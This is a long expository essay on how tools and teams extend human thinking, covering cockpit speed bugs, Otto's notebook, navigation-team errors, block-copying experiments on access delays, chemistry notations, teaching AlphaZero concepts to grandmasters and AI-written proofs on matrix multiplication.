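When the speed is wrong, the pilot monitoring it says something like "five knots fast", so the other pilot can hear the error while watching the runway.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) count time as one of the dimensions over which people distribute thinking, along with other people and objects. In the cockpit, for example, pilots find the landing speeds while they have little else to do and use them when they are busy. A speed bug, a marker on the rim of the airspeed indicator, is much less likely than a memorised number to change in between. Hutchins makes a strong case that the bugs change the task, but he does not report how often pilots get their speeds wrong with and without them, or establish how much safer or faster the landing becomes.

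### Do tools amplify ability?

Speed bugs let pilots do the job by looking, but they don't improve the pilots' memories. Hutchins therefore thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as many people would. He writes that "speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds" and argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers them.

He takes the argument from the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, who made it in 1980 about writing. Someone who writes down a list and reads it later is using reading and writing to do a job that memory would otherwise have done, without strengthening their memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the same analysis to a shopping list.

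In 1991, Donald Norman accepted two descriptions of what a tool such as a list does: it amplifies an ability, and it changes the task. To an outside observer, a person remembers more with a list than without one, so the list seems to have amplified the person's memory. For the person, the list has replaced one task with three others: writing the list, remembering to consult it and reading it.

The two descriptions lead to different expectations about who will do well. When a tool amplifies ability, as a megaphone amplifies a voice, the people who were best without it keep their lead. But if one navigator can divide twice as fast as another, that lead disappears once both use the three-minute rule, because neither has to divide. Foldit is another case, since few of its best players worked in biochemistry. Some tools do amplify ability, such as the telescope in the alidade. It lets an operator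 recognise landmarks in the usual way from further off, and a person with poor eyesight or no knowledge of the harbour will still do worse with it.

With most of these navigation tools, the user's performance depends on the steps the tool has not replaced. These steps are often simple, such as copying speeds from a card, where a pilot's most frequent mistake is probably swapping two digits.

### Otto's notebook

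Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) go further than Hutchins in what they count as part of a mind. In *The extended mind*, they imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in the notebook and goes there. A woman called Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. The notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in Inga's, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked, and that some of his beliefs are in the notebook.

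The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this claim about beliefs from a weaker one in the same paper, that a tool can be part of the process of thinking. For example, a calculator might be part of that process for someone who always carries it and uses it constantly. Gertler finds the claim about beliefs more contentious.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but not every book in the library, because he always has the notebook with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also accepted each fact as true when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that belief requires this. Ready access can be hard to maintain. In *The Notebook*, a short story about Otto in Philosophy Now, his nephew persuades him to move to a laptop because the notebook is full and hard to search.

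Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa are the best-known critics of the argument. They object that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. A thermostat responds to the air in a room, but the air is not part of the thermostat. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Because the two work so differently, Adams and Aizawa see little hope for a single science of both.

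Clark has answered that some of what goes on in the head also depends on convention. A person can reason with imagined overlapping circles, which represent sets only because logicians decided they should. Similarly, one of the beads on a mental abacus is worth five by agreement, yet moving it is surely part of the user's thinking. This weakens the objection about meaning but not the one about connection, because the imagined beads, unlike the notebook, are in the brain.

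Whether Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind does not affect how well he finds museums. If Inga recalls the address in one second and Otto needs twenty to look it up, he is nineteen seconds slower under either description.

The conditions that Clark and Chalmers set do affect performance, however. Poor access slows every consultation. Trusting a source without checking it saves time but lets its mistakes through. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building thinking systems out of brains and tools is basic human nature, and that AI continues this. He mentions evidence that human Go players began to make more novel moves after programs surpassed them. But he thinks people will have to get better at judging what to trust and when. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an address has no part in producing the answer. The automatic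 trust that made the notebook seem like memory is therefore much riskier with a chatbot.

### How teams lose information

A bearing can be garbled each time one person passes it to another between the alidade and the chart. Suppose there are four handoffs, and people garble one bearing in 200 at each. About 2% of bearings would then be wrong, and nearly 6% of fixes, since each fix uses three bearings. A team taking twenty fixes an hour would plot more than one wrong position an hour on average.

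In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched and recorded. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of their errors, so hardly any reached the final result. Seifert and Hutchins give no figures, and an observer may miss some of the same mistakes as the team, but they had recordings to go back to.

Much of the checking happens on the chart. The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at exactly one point, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. Suppose one landmark is due north of the ship, another is due east, and a third is 3,000 yards to the south-west, on a bearing of 225. If the recorder writes 235, the third line misses the ship by 520 yards and the longest side of the triangle is about 1,100 yards, which the plotter can hardly overlook. With only the northern and south-western landmarks,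 the two lines would have crossed more than 600 yards from the ship, and nothing on the chart would have looked wrong. Even with three bearings, the chart doesn't reveal a compass error that is the same for all of them if the ship and the landmarks lie on one circle, because the lines still meet at a single point in the wrong place.

The operators at the alidades could catch many errors earlier, but often they don't. Seifert and Hutchins describe them as "meter readers" who report three digits without thinking about the direction they represent. They know what the numbers are for, but their task gives them no reason to think about it. A display of all 360 degrees might help them notice that a lighthouse to the east cannot have a bearing of 270. It could also cause errors, because an operator who expects 092 may be more inclined to see it.

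Sailors are good at recognising one another's mistakes because they tend to receive information from people doing jobs they have already done themselves. Beginners take bearings, and with experience they move on to recording and plotting. Nobody seems to have planned this advantage. Seifert and Hutchins give an example from another task. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour. An experienced colleague saw at once that a ship that went on to that point would get back late.

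If the ship was 10 miles out and doing 10 knots, for instance, the novice's mark was 40 miles out. The ship would reach it at three and get back at seven. The right method is to set aside the hour needed to return from the present position, then split the remaining three hours equally between sailing farther out and coming back to that position. The ship would sail west for an hour and a half and turn round 25 miles out.

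Correcting each other takes attention, and team members have less to spare when the work is difficult and errors are more frequent. Suppose a team normally makes ten errors an hour and misses 1% of them. If a difficult harbour doubles the number of errors and the team now misses 10%, undetected errors rise twentyfold, from one every ten hours to two an hour. Communication between members is also limited. Only one person at a time can use the telephone circuit, and operators report a bearing as three digits, which don't show whether they were certain of the landmark. Seifert and Hutchins found that people who noticed a mistake sometimes only complained or urged the other person to do better, because they had their own work to do.

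Some ships appoint an evaluator, who watches the process without doing any of the calculation. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may find an error later than someone doing the work would have. Without an evaluator, everyone can easily do their own part correctly while the process as a whole goes wrong. Keller and Bazerman write that on the *Palau*, no one person at any moment is aware of everything going on.

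A team can even change its methods without anyone having designed the change. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, tells of a ship that lost its gyrocompass while entering harbour. The operators could then measure directions only from the ship's bow, and someone had to convert each one:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Converting a relative bearing to a true one means adding the ship's heading and two corrections: deviation, for the ship's own magnetism, and variation, the angle between magnetic and true north. Converting three bearings separately takes nine additions, but adding up the heading and corrections first, since they are the same for all three, reduces the total to five. After a rather chaotic search, the navigation team settled into a stable way of sharing the work. Hutchins argues that its members arrived at this division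 of labour by adjusting to what seemed to be required of each of them, and that they understood it only after it existed. A team can therefore find a good arrangement without planning it, but it could also drift into a bad one in the same way, and nobody would be in a position to notice.

Cockpits have a related weakness. The two pilots compare their dials with each other and with the card, which catches a marker in the wrong place. But if both have worked from a card for 102,000 pounds in an aircraft that weighs 122,000, the dials and card will all agree, and the landing speed will be about 117 knots instead of 128. Someone has to look at the weight display again to find the mistake. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set its speeds, though he acknowledges that it happens and sometimes makes headlines. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his account does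 not adequately describe how cockpits work.

Wider channels would prevent some of these losses but can create another problem. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020) reproduces a passage from *Cognition in the Wild* in which Hutchins describes simulating groups whose members each try to interpret the same events. As he made the members more persuasive, they rushed to a shared interpretation and then hardly responded to further evidence. He concludes that a single giant mind made of closely connected members would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual.

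A group can lose accuracy when its members copy one another. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right and decide independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 70% of the time, however fast its members can talk. Yudkowsky blamed slow human speech for the defeat of the thousands of people who played Kasparov as a team. Faster communication would have let them share more analysis, but it would have helped their judgement only if enough of them had first studied the position for themselves.

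## The cost of access

Looking something up on a page or a screen takes time, often less than a second. Even delays this short affect how often people look, how much they try to remember and how many mistakes they make. In the early 1990s, Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe, Jeff Pelz and others at the University of Rochester began to study this with a simple task, copying a pattern of coloured blocks.

### Copying eight blocks

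*Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995) describes a version with real Duplo bricks. A board has separate areas for the model, the loose blocks and the copy. The model is a pattern of eight blocks in four colours. The participant has to copy it as quickly as possible without mistakes, moving one block at a time with one hand, while a headband camera records where they look.

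To place a block, people need to know its colour and position. In a preliminary experiment in which the model disappeared, people copied patterns of up to four blocks from memory with few errors, so two careful looks should be enough for eight blocks. But when the model stayed in view, they looked at it about 1.5 times per block, or twelve times in all. The most common sequence was to look at the model, pick up a block, look at the model again and put the block down. Pelz thinks people got the colour from the first look and the position from the second, so they never had to remember more than one fact at a time.

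People learned parts of the pattern as they copied it. They looked at the model 2.0 times for the first block and 1.2 times for the last. In *Learning to Form Visual Chunks*, people who copied the same patterns repeatedly came to look at them much less. *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997), a commentary on the Rochester research, suggests that people may look so often because the task is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because people in a later experiment had ten patterns to practise on and still looked back about six times per pattern.

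### What a delay changes

Gray, Sims and colleagues, in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), used a computer version of the task in which a grey box covered the model. The model appeared as soon as the mouse pointer reached the box for some participants, and one second later for others. The delay reduced the average number of looks per pattern from 6.4 to 4.1. With the delay, the first look lasted 2.3 seconds instead of 1.2, and people then placed 2.9 blocks correctly instead of 1.9. Both groups could look at the model for as long as they liked once it appeared, so only the wait can explain the difference.

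Another experiment compared six delays, with about 18 students for each.

| Delay | Looks per pattern | Length of first look | Blocks placed after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.6 | 1.6 s | 2.0 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 1.7 s | 2.4 |
| 0.4 s | 4.5 | 1.9 s | 2.5 |
| 0.8 s | 3.7 | 2.4 s | 2.9 |
| 1.6 s | 3.5 | 3.6 s | 3.1 |
| 3.2 s | 2.9 | 4.6 s | 3.6 |

With the longest delay, people would have waited 18 seconds per pattern if they had still looked 5.6 times. They looked 2.9 times instead and waited about 9 seconds, though their first look took three seconds longer.

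A harder mouse movement has the same effect as a delay. In a third experiment, people had to click a button to see the model, and Gray and colleagues varied the button's size. The time it takes to reach a target with a mouse roughly follows Fitts's law:

time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*D*/*W* + 1)

Here *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. With the usual values for a mouse (*a* = 0.05 seconds and *b* = 0.1), the largest button took about 0.22 seconds to reach and the smallest, 8 pixels wide, took about 0.67. The extra time, less than half a second, reduced the number of looks from 5.1 to 3.5.

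Outside the laboratory, delays are often unpredictable. A web page may load at once or take several seconds. Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, had 15 people copy patterns of six unfamiliar shapes. They placed about 1.35 shapes per look without a delay and between 2.4 and 2.7 with a two-second delay, whether it was always two seconds or varied between zero and four. Remembering more per look made them less accurate and slower. They made 0.3 mistakes per pattern without a delay and between 0.7 and 1.0 with one, and took about five seconds longer, not counting waiting time.

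People remembered less when they had no control over when they could look. In another experiment by Hoogerbrugge and colleagues, the shapes appeared and disappeared on a schedule. When the shapes were out of sight two-thirds of the time, people still looked 6.6 times per pattern and placed only about one shape per look, compared with 7.7 looks when the shapes were always visible. The shapes were hard to remember, and people may not have had long enough to learn two at once.

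Distance also has a fairly small effect on how much people remember from each look. Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, had 24 people copy arrangements of eight objects in virtual reality. When they hardly had to turn to see the model, people usually remembered one fact at a time, either which object they needed or where it went. When they had to turn through 135 degrees, they remembered about two facts on average, equivalent to one object and its place. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, had 60 people copy patterns of six tilted bars, using the arrow keys to move between the model and the copy. Moving the model from five squares away to eight raised the number of bars they placed per look only from 1.41 to 1.58. Visual memory holds about four items in standard laboratory tests, so people in both experiments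 were using much less memory than they had.

### Perfect information a click away

Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, studied a task closer to ordinary office work. They asked 72 students to program a simulated video recorder. For each television show, the students had to set the start time, end time, day and channel, and get everything right twice in a row before moving to the next. One group could see these details on the screen throughout. Another had to click a grey box to see each detail. A third had to memorize the details and pass a test before every attempt.

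Gray and Fu estimated how long it takes to get a piece of information from each source, using models of how people recall facts and move their eyes and hands.

| Source | Time |
|---|---|
| Memory, well learned | 0.1–0.3 s |
| Screen, in plain view | 0.5 s |
| Memory, half learned | 0.5–1 s |
| Screen, after moving the mouse and clicking | 1–1.5 s |

From these figures, the researchers predicted that the students who had to click would often rely on half-learned details, because recalling them is usually quicker than clicking, and the results bore this out. The students who had learned the details by heart needed the fewest attempts. Those who had to click needed the most, though they did not differ significantly from those who had everything in view. In successful attempts, the students who had to click did so only 1.3 times on average for four details, and they almost never clicked to check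 a setting they had just made. They had seen some of the details in earlier attempts, but evidently did not remember them as well as they thought.

Relying on memory was a poor choice. Recalling a half-learned detail instead of clicking saves about half a second, or two seconds for all four details. If a failed attempt adds a minute, clicking every time is worthwhile as long as it prevents one failure in thirty attempts. Gray and Fu think people make such choices too quickly to consider the whole task, so they save half a second on the current step even if they lose a minute later.

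People may rely on memory instead of a reference source when the source takes a moment to open. For example, a chemist who half remembers a constant may type it in from memory although the correct value is in another window.

### Saving time or saving memory

Psychologists have two explanations for why people look back as often as they do. Ballard and his colleagues think people avoid relying on memory even when looking takes longer, a view others call the minimum memory hypothesis. According to the soft constraints hypothesis, a second of remembering counts the same as a second of looking, and people choose whichever mixture of the two is fastest. Gray and colleagues call this tendency soft because training or a deliberate decision can override it.

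Ballard's timings seem to favour the first explanation. People took 3 seconds over a block when they looked at the model twice and 1.5 seconds when they looked once, yet they mostly looked twice. But Gray and colleagues point out that people looked once mainly towards the end of a pattern, when they had already seen the model many times. They may have placed those last blocks faster because they had already learned them.

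To test their explanation, Gray and colleagues calculated how long copying a pattern should take if a person begins by memorising anywhere from one to eight blocks, allowing for forgetting. Without a delay, beginning with two blocks is fastest, at 26.4 seconds in total, and beginning with all eight is slowest, at 27.9. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, beginning with all eight becomes the fastest, at 37.6 seconds, compared with 39.7 for beginning with one. At each delay, a simulated person who tended to choose the faster options placed almost exactly as many blocks after the first look as the participants did.

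This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gray and colleagues had adjusted four numbers in the simulation to produce it. With the same four numbers, the simulation also came close to the number and length of people's looks, which is stronger evidence. But Gray and colleagues had no rival simulation to compare it with, since nobody had stated the minimum memory hypothesis precisely enough to program. The best and worst choices also differ by only about two seconds, so choosing badly wastes little time.

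Other experiments suggest that people do choose badly, and in both directions. Melnik, Schüler and colleagues (2018), in *The World as an External Memory*, had 20 people copy pictures of Lego models. A delay of 0.7 seconds reduced the number of looks from 7.9 to 5.2 per model. But the copying itself took 22.9 seconds instead of 20.1, not counting the delays. With the delays included, the totals are:

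- looking less: 22.9 + 5.2 × 0.7 = 26.5 seconds
- carrying on as before: 20.1 + 7.9 × 0.7 = 25.6 seconds

So people would have finished about a second sooner if they had ignored the delay and kept their old habits. The comparison is a little uncertain because the time limit was longer with the delay, so the average may include some slower attempts.

Draschkow and colleagues found the opposite mistake. People finished sooner when they remembered more per look, up to two or three facts, but when the model was close by they usually remembered only one. They seem to have worked more slowly to use their memories less, as Ballard would expect. But some arrangements may have been easier, so that people both remembered more of them and copied them faster.

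Zheng and colleagues measured each participant's visual memory separately and found that it had almost no relation to how many bars the person placed per look. If people looked back to spare a scarce memory, those with the best memories should have looked back least. When another 60 people had only 30 seconds per pattern, those with better memories placed fewer bars per look and were more likely to copy one bar at a time throughout. This fits the finding in navigation that people who were good at division lost their advantage when tools removed the need to divide.

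Habit also matters. Psychonomic Society's *The transcendental mind* describes an experiment by Patrick and colleagues in which one group copied 30 patterns with a 2.5-second delay and another copied 30 without one. Both groups then copied ten more patterns without a delay. After their first look, people who had practised with the delay placed 2.86 blocks and the others placed 2.14, so the first group was still partly adapted to the delay.

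The experiments suggest that people try to save time but judge it roughly, using habit and whatever is quickest at the moment. Slower access makes them look less and remember more, which can be useful. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues found in *Improving Memory after Interruption* (2009) that people who had to wait for the model recalled more of it in a surprise test and resumed the task more easily after an interruption, but took longer to finish.

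### Ten bits a second

Faster connections between people and their tools would reduce these delays, but people can use only a limited amount of information per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

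A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded requires memorising its arrangement first. There are about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion can memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. The senses collect information roughly a hundred million times faster, at around a billion bits per second.

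In a 2025 reply, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. People constantly adjust their balance and grip without thinking about it, and a count of keystrokes includes none of this. The objection is relevant to some tools, such as virtual reality that lets a chemist explore a molecule by hand. Its advantage over a mouse came largely from letting people look and pull at the same time. The lower figure is more relevant when someone has to state a question or report a conclusion.

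At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 100 minutes to take in the roughly 3,600 coordinates of myoglobin, if each has five digits. Someone looking at a drawing of the molecule gets something useful within a second without taking in the coordinates, because the visual system picks out a spiral or a cleft and discards nearly everything else. Here the gain comes from the form of the information, since sending the same table of numbers to the brain faster would not have revealed the cleft.

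Bostrom uses a similar argument in *Superintelligence* against the idea that brain implants will make people much more intelligent. The retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. He argues that human thought is limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data. An implant that delivered more data would help little unless the brain also had better machinery for interpreting it. Zheng and Meister similarly expect a person with an implant to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

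The experiments on access partly support Bostrom. Putting information in plain view reduces access time from about 1.25 seconds to half a second, and requires only a larger screen. An implant could remove at most the remaining half second. A person who then spends 30 seconds thinking about what the information means would hardly notice the difference.

But the argument is weaker for information going the other way. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3 bits per second, so an implant that reached 10 would triple their speed. It would do much more for someone who is paralysed and can't type at all. Access that felt as quick as memory might also prevent mistakes like those the students with the video recorder made because clicking was slightly too slow.

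### Counting exchanges

The time that a person needs to finish a task with a tool is roughly

*T* = *n* × *c* + *t*

where *n* is the number of exchanges, *c* is the time each one takes the person, and *t* is the time the tool spends working. Suppose a chemist wants to find the best of 10,000 variants of a molecule, and a program can calculate a score for each in a thousandth of a second, so that *t* is 10 seconds. The midpoints of Gray and Fu's estimates are 1.25 seconds for a click and 0.2 seconds for recalling something well learned.

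| Method | Exchanges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Click to see each score | 10,000 | about 3.5 hours |
| Recall each score from memory | none | about 33 minutes |
| Ask the program for the best variant | 1 | about 11 seconds |

Nobody would memorise 10,000 scores, but the second row shows that if a person had them built in, recalling them would be about six times faster than clicking. Letting the program run the whole loop is more than a thousand times faster than clicking, because it removes nearly all the exchanges instead of shortening each one. Even if the chemist needs ten minutes to write the instructions, the job takes less than a third as long as it would from memory.

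Writing instructions is worthwhile only for large enough jobs. At 1.25 seconds per click, ten minutes is enough for 480 clicks, so for a few dozen variants the chemist might as well look at each score. For 10,000 variants, writing instructions is clearly better. If an AI agent writes them in a few seconds, much smaller jobs are worth automating, though the agent also has to wait for outside programs to respond.

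The program can run the loop only if someone can tell it what to look for. It is easy to tell it to find the lowest energy but hard to describe a shape that looks promising, so the chemist has to look at the molecules. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 molecules would take 83 hours, or about ten working days. In practice, the chemist would look only at the 100 molecules the program scored best, which takes 50 minutes. This works well if the score predicts what the chemist would have liked, but otherwise the program may discard the best molecule before anyone sees it.

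An AI with a built-in representation of molecules would have a much larger advantage here. If it could recognise a promising shape in 0.2 seconds, it could look at all 10,000 in 33 minutes without relying on the score. So the advantage depends more on how often a task requires a judgement that nobody can turn into a rule than on how many calculations it requires.

The formula also treats *n* and *c* as independent, but in the block-copying experiments, people made fewer exchanges when each one took longer. They waited less than the formula would predict from their original habits, but they spent more time memorising and sometimes made more mistakes. A better estimate would add the time spent finding and correcting those mistakes. The time for each exchange should also include interpreting the answer, which often takes far longer than the click.

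### A ceiling on the gain

However fast a tool becomes, the person's own work still takes time. If a person works for two hours of a ten-hour job and a tool for the other eight, even an infinitely fast tool would make the whole job only five times faster. Making the tool ten times faster would already make the job 3.6 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster would raise this only to 4.8. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It also shows how little a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would help researchers who spend half their time waiting for computers.

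The ceiling also applies to an AI, but in reverse. Suppose an AI uses the same tool and can do the person's two hours of work in 12 minutes.

| Speed of the tool | Person with the tool | AI with the tool | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 hours | 8.2 hours | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 hours | 1 hour | 2.8 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 hours | 17 minutes | 7.4 times |
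| instant | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 10 times |

With a slow tool, the AI is hardly better off than the person, since both spend most of their time waiting. A faster tool can help people a great deal, but it also increases the AI's relative advantage, because thinking makes up a larger share of the remaining time. A tool that does part of the thinking, such as a program that judges the molecules itself, has a different effect. If it did half of the person's two hours of work and half of the AI's 12 minutes, it would save the person an hour and the AI only six minutes.

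The person's share of the work can also change. A chemist whose simulation finishes in five minutes instead of eight hours will probably run several more the same day, and has to read the results of each one.

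## The cost of translation, and domains without a notation

Someone who can read an answer in half a second may still misunderstand it, or may have asked the wrong question. The cost of translation includes these mistakes, which people can make at three points.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem in the tool's terms | A chemist asks a program for the arrangement of a molecule with the lowest energy | The chemist wanted the arrangements in which the molecule spends most of its time, and these may be different |
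| Interpreting the output | A biologist looks at a drawing of a predicted protein | The biologist trusts the angle between two parts, which was little more than a guess |
| Carrying a result to another tool | One program gives energies in kilocalories and the next expects kilojoules | Every energy is too small by a factor of 4.2 |

None of these mistakes produces an error message. The third looks the most mechanical, but people are surprisingly bad at it even when the two formats contain the same information.

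### Three drawings of the same molecule

Students of organic chemistry learn several ways to draw a molecule on flat paper. Psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested how well they convert between three of them:

- A dash-wedge diagram shows the molecule from the side. Wedges are bonds that point towards the reader, and dashed lines are bonds that point away.
- A Newman projection looks along the bond between two carbon atoms, so that the front atom hides the rear one. A circle separates the bonds of the two atoms.
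- A Fischer projection shows the chain of carbon atoms running down the page. Horizontal bonds point towards the reader, and the two ends of the chain point away.

Padalkar and Hegarty (2014), in *Models as Feedback*, call these drawings informationally equivalent, in Larkin and Simon's sense. The hard part of converting one into another is preserving the spatial arrangement of the atoms. Four different groups around a carbon atom can be arranged in two mirror-image ways, like a left and a right glove, and the two molecules can behave very differently in the body.

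It is easy to turn a molecule into its mirror image by accident when using a Fischer projection, because the drawing can't be rotated freely like a photograph. If someone turns the projection of a single carbon atom with four different groups attached by 90 degrees, the bonds that pointed towards the reader now point away, and the drawing represents the mirror-image molecule.

Students who had met all three drawings in a chemistry course converted only about 25% correctly, roughly what guessing would produce. The molecules in Padalkar and Hegarty's study had two carbon atoms of this kind and therefore four possible arrangements, so a student who attached every group to the right atom and guessed the arrangement would be right a quarter of the time. Before any training, students in one group attached the groups correctly in 84% of their drawings, and 24% of those drawings had the right arrangement.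 In the other group, the figures were 91% and 34%. The students had evidently learned how the drawings show which atoms are joined, but were not much better than chance at the arrangement in space.

A ball-and-stick model shows the arrangement of atoms directly, and the student can turn it by hand instead of mentally. *Promoting Representational Competence with Molecular Models in Organic Chemistry* (Stull, Gainer and colleagues, 2017) reviews seven experiments with such models. In the first, each of 30 students had the right model within reach for every problem, but more than half never touched one, and only one used them every time. In Padalkar and Hegarty's *Improving Representational Competence in Chemistry with Model-Based Feedback*, six students who thought aloud while they worked were confident despite making many errors, so they saw little reason to try the models.

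In the second experiment, researchers gave models to half of 64 students and encouraged them to use the models. This group did better than the other by about half the usual spread between students. But 19 of the 32 seldom turned the model to match the drawing they had to make, and they did no better than students without one. Across these early experiments, students who used the models got between 45% and 66% right. Since students chose whether to use the models, the more able ones may have been more willing to do so.

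Padalkar and Hegarty's training experiment is better evidence because everyone in the trained group had to use the models. After drawing six molecules, these students checked each drawing by trying to turn the model until it matched, which is possible only if the drawing is correct. They redrew any that were wrong. On the next 12 problems, they averaged 9.8 correct (82%). A comparison group that had the same models available but took a five-minute break instead of the training averaged 5.4 (45%). In a further experiment, just telling students which drawings were wrong did not help significantly, while practice in matching models to drawings did.

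Some of the benefit remained when students worked without the models. A week later, those who had trained with them were still better at the conversions, by about half the usual spread in scores. In this respect, a molecular model is more like an abacus than a calculator. Plastic models and on-screen models moved with a mouse and keyboard worked equally well. The device mattered far more when people tried to tie a protein into a knot in virtual reality, which is much harder than turning a small, stiff molecule.

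A program that stores the positions of the atoms can produce all three drawings without mistakes, so a chemist does not have to do these conversions by hand. The chemist still has to see the right molecule in the drawing.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chemists designed the notations that the students translated between, but nobody has designed a notation for the numbers inside a neural network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, computes many thousands of these numbers for every position. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the numbers reflect many concepts that human players use, although nobody had built those concepts into the program.

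Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number *z* in a layer of the network. The weights give every position a score:

score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + *v*₃*z*₃ + …

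One of the layers they used has 16,384 such numbers. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along many continuations and prefers one. The researchers searched by computer for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score, position by position, than the rejected ones. The search kept the weights as small as possible, so that most were zero and the concept depended on only some of the numbers.

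This method produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. The researchers first filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions that fitted the concept and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

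The second filter was novelty. A concept passed if the researchers could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, never saw a name or description of any concept. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance exposes the black king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position,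 whereas White would be lost without the pawn's advance.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

"Correct" means the player chose AlphaZero's move. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses totaling 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

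A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, so some of the gain could come from practice, or from realising that the answers tended to be strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, and reply that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. A better test would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts and see whether they improve as much as the others.

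The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because its filter may discard the ideas that are hardest to translate. The filter removes patterns that fit only one position, which is no great loss, but it also removes any idea that a weaker version of AlphaZero fails to pick up from examples. The study also didn't consider concepts that don't take the form of a weighted sum. Even for the concepts they taught to players, Schut and colleagues admit they could not always tell what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They taught through examples instead of a notation, which works best with a pupil who already knows the game extremely well.

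### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians already have good notations, and in the autumn of 2026 they had to use them to read a large number of proofs written by AI systems. One of the most discussed proofs is about matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The same method works for larger matrices if one splits each into four blocks. Each doubling of the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.81 steps instead of *n*³.

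The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. Decades of work had lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371. OpenAI then published an AI-generated proof, dated 2 October 2026, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. A second paper, released on 24 November, proved that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes both results and how others had assessed them by the end of November.

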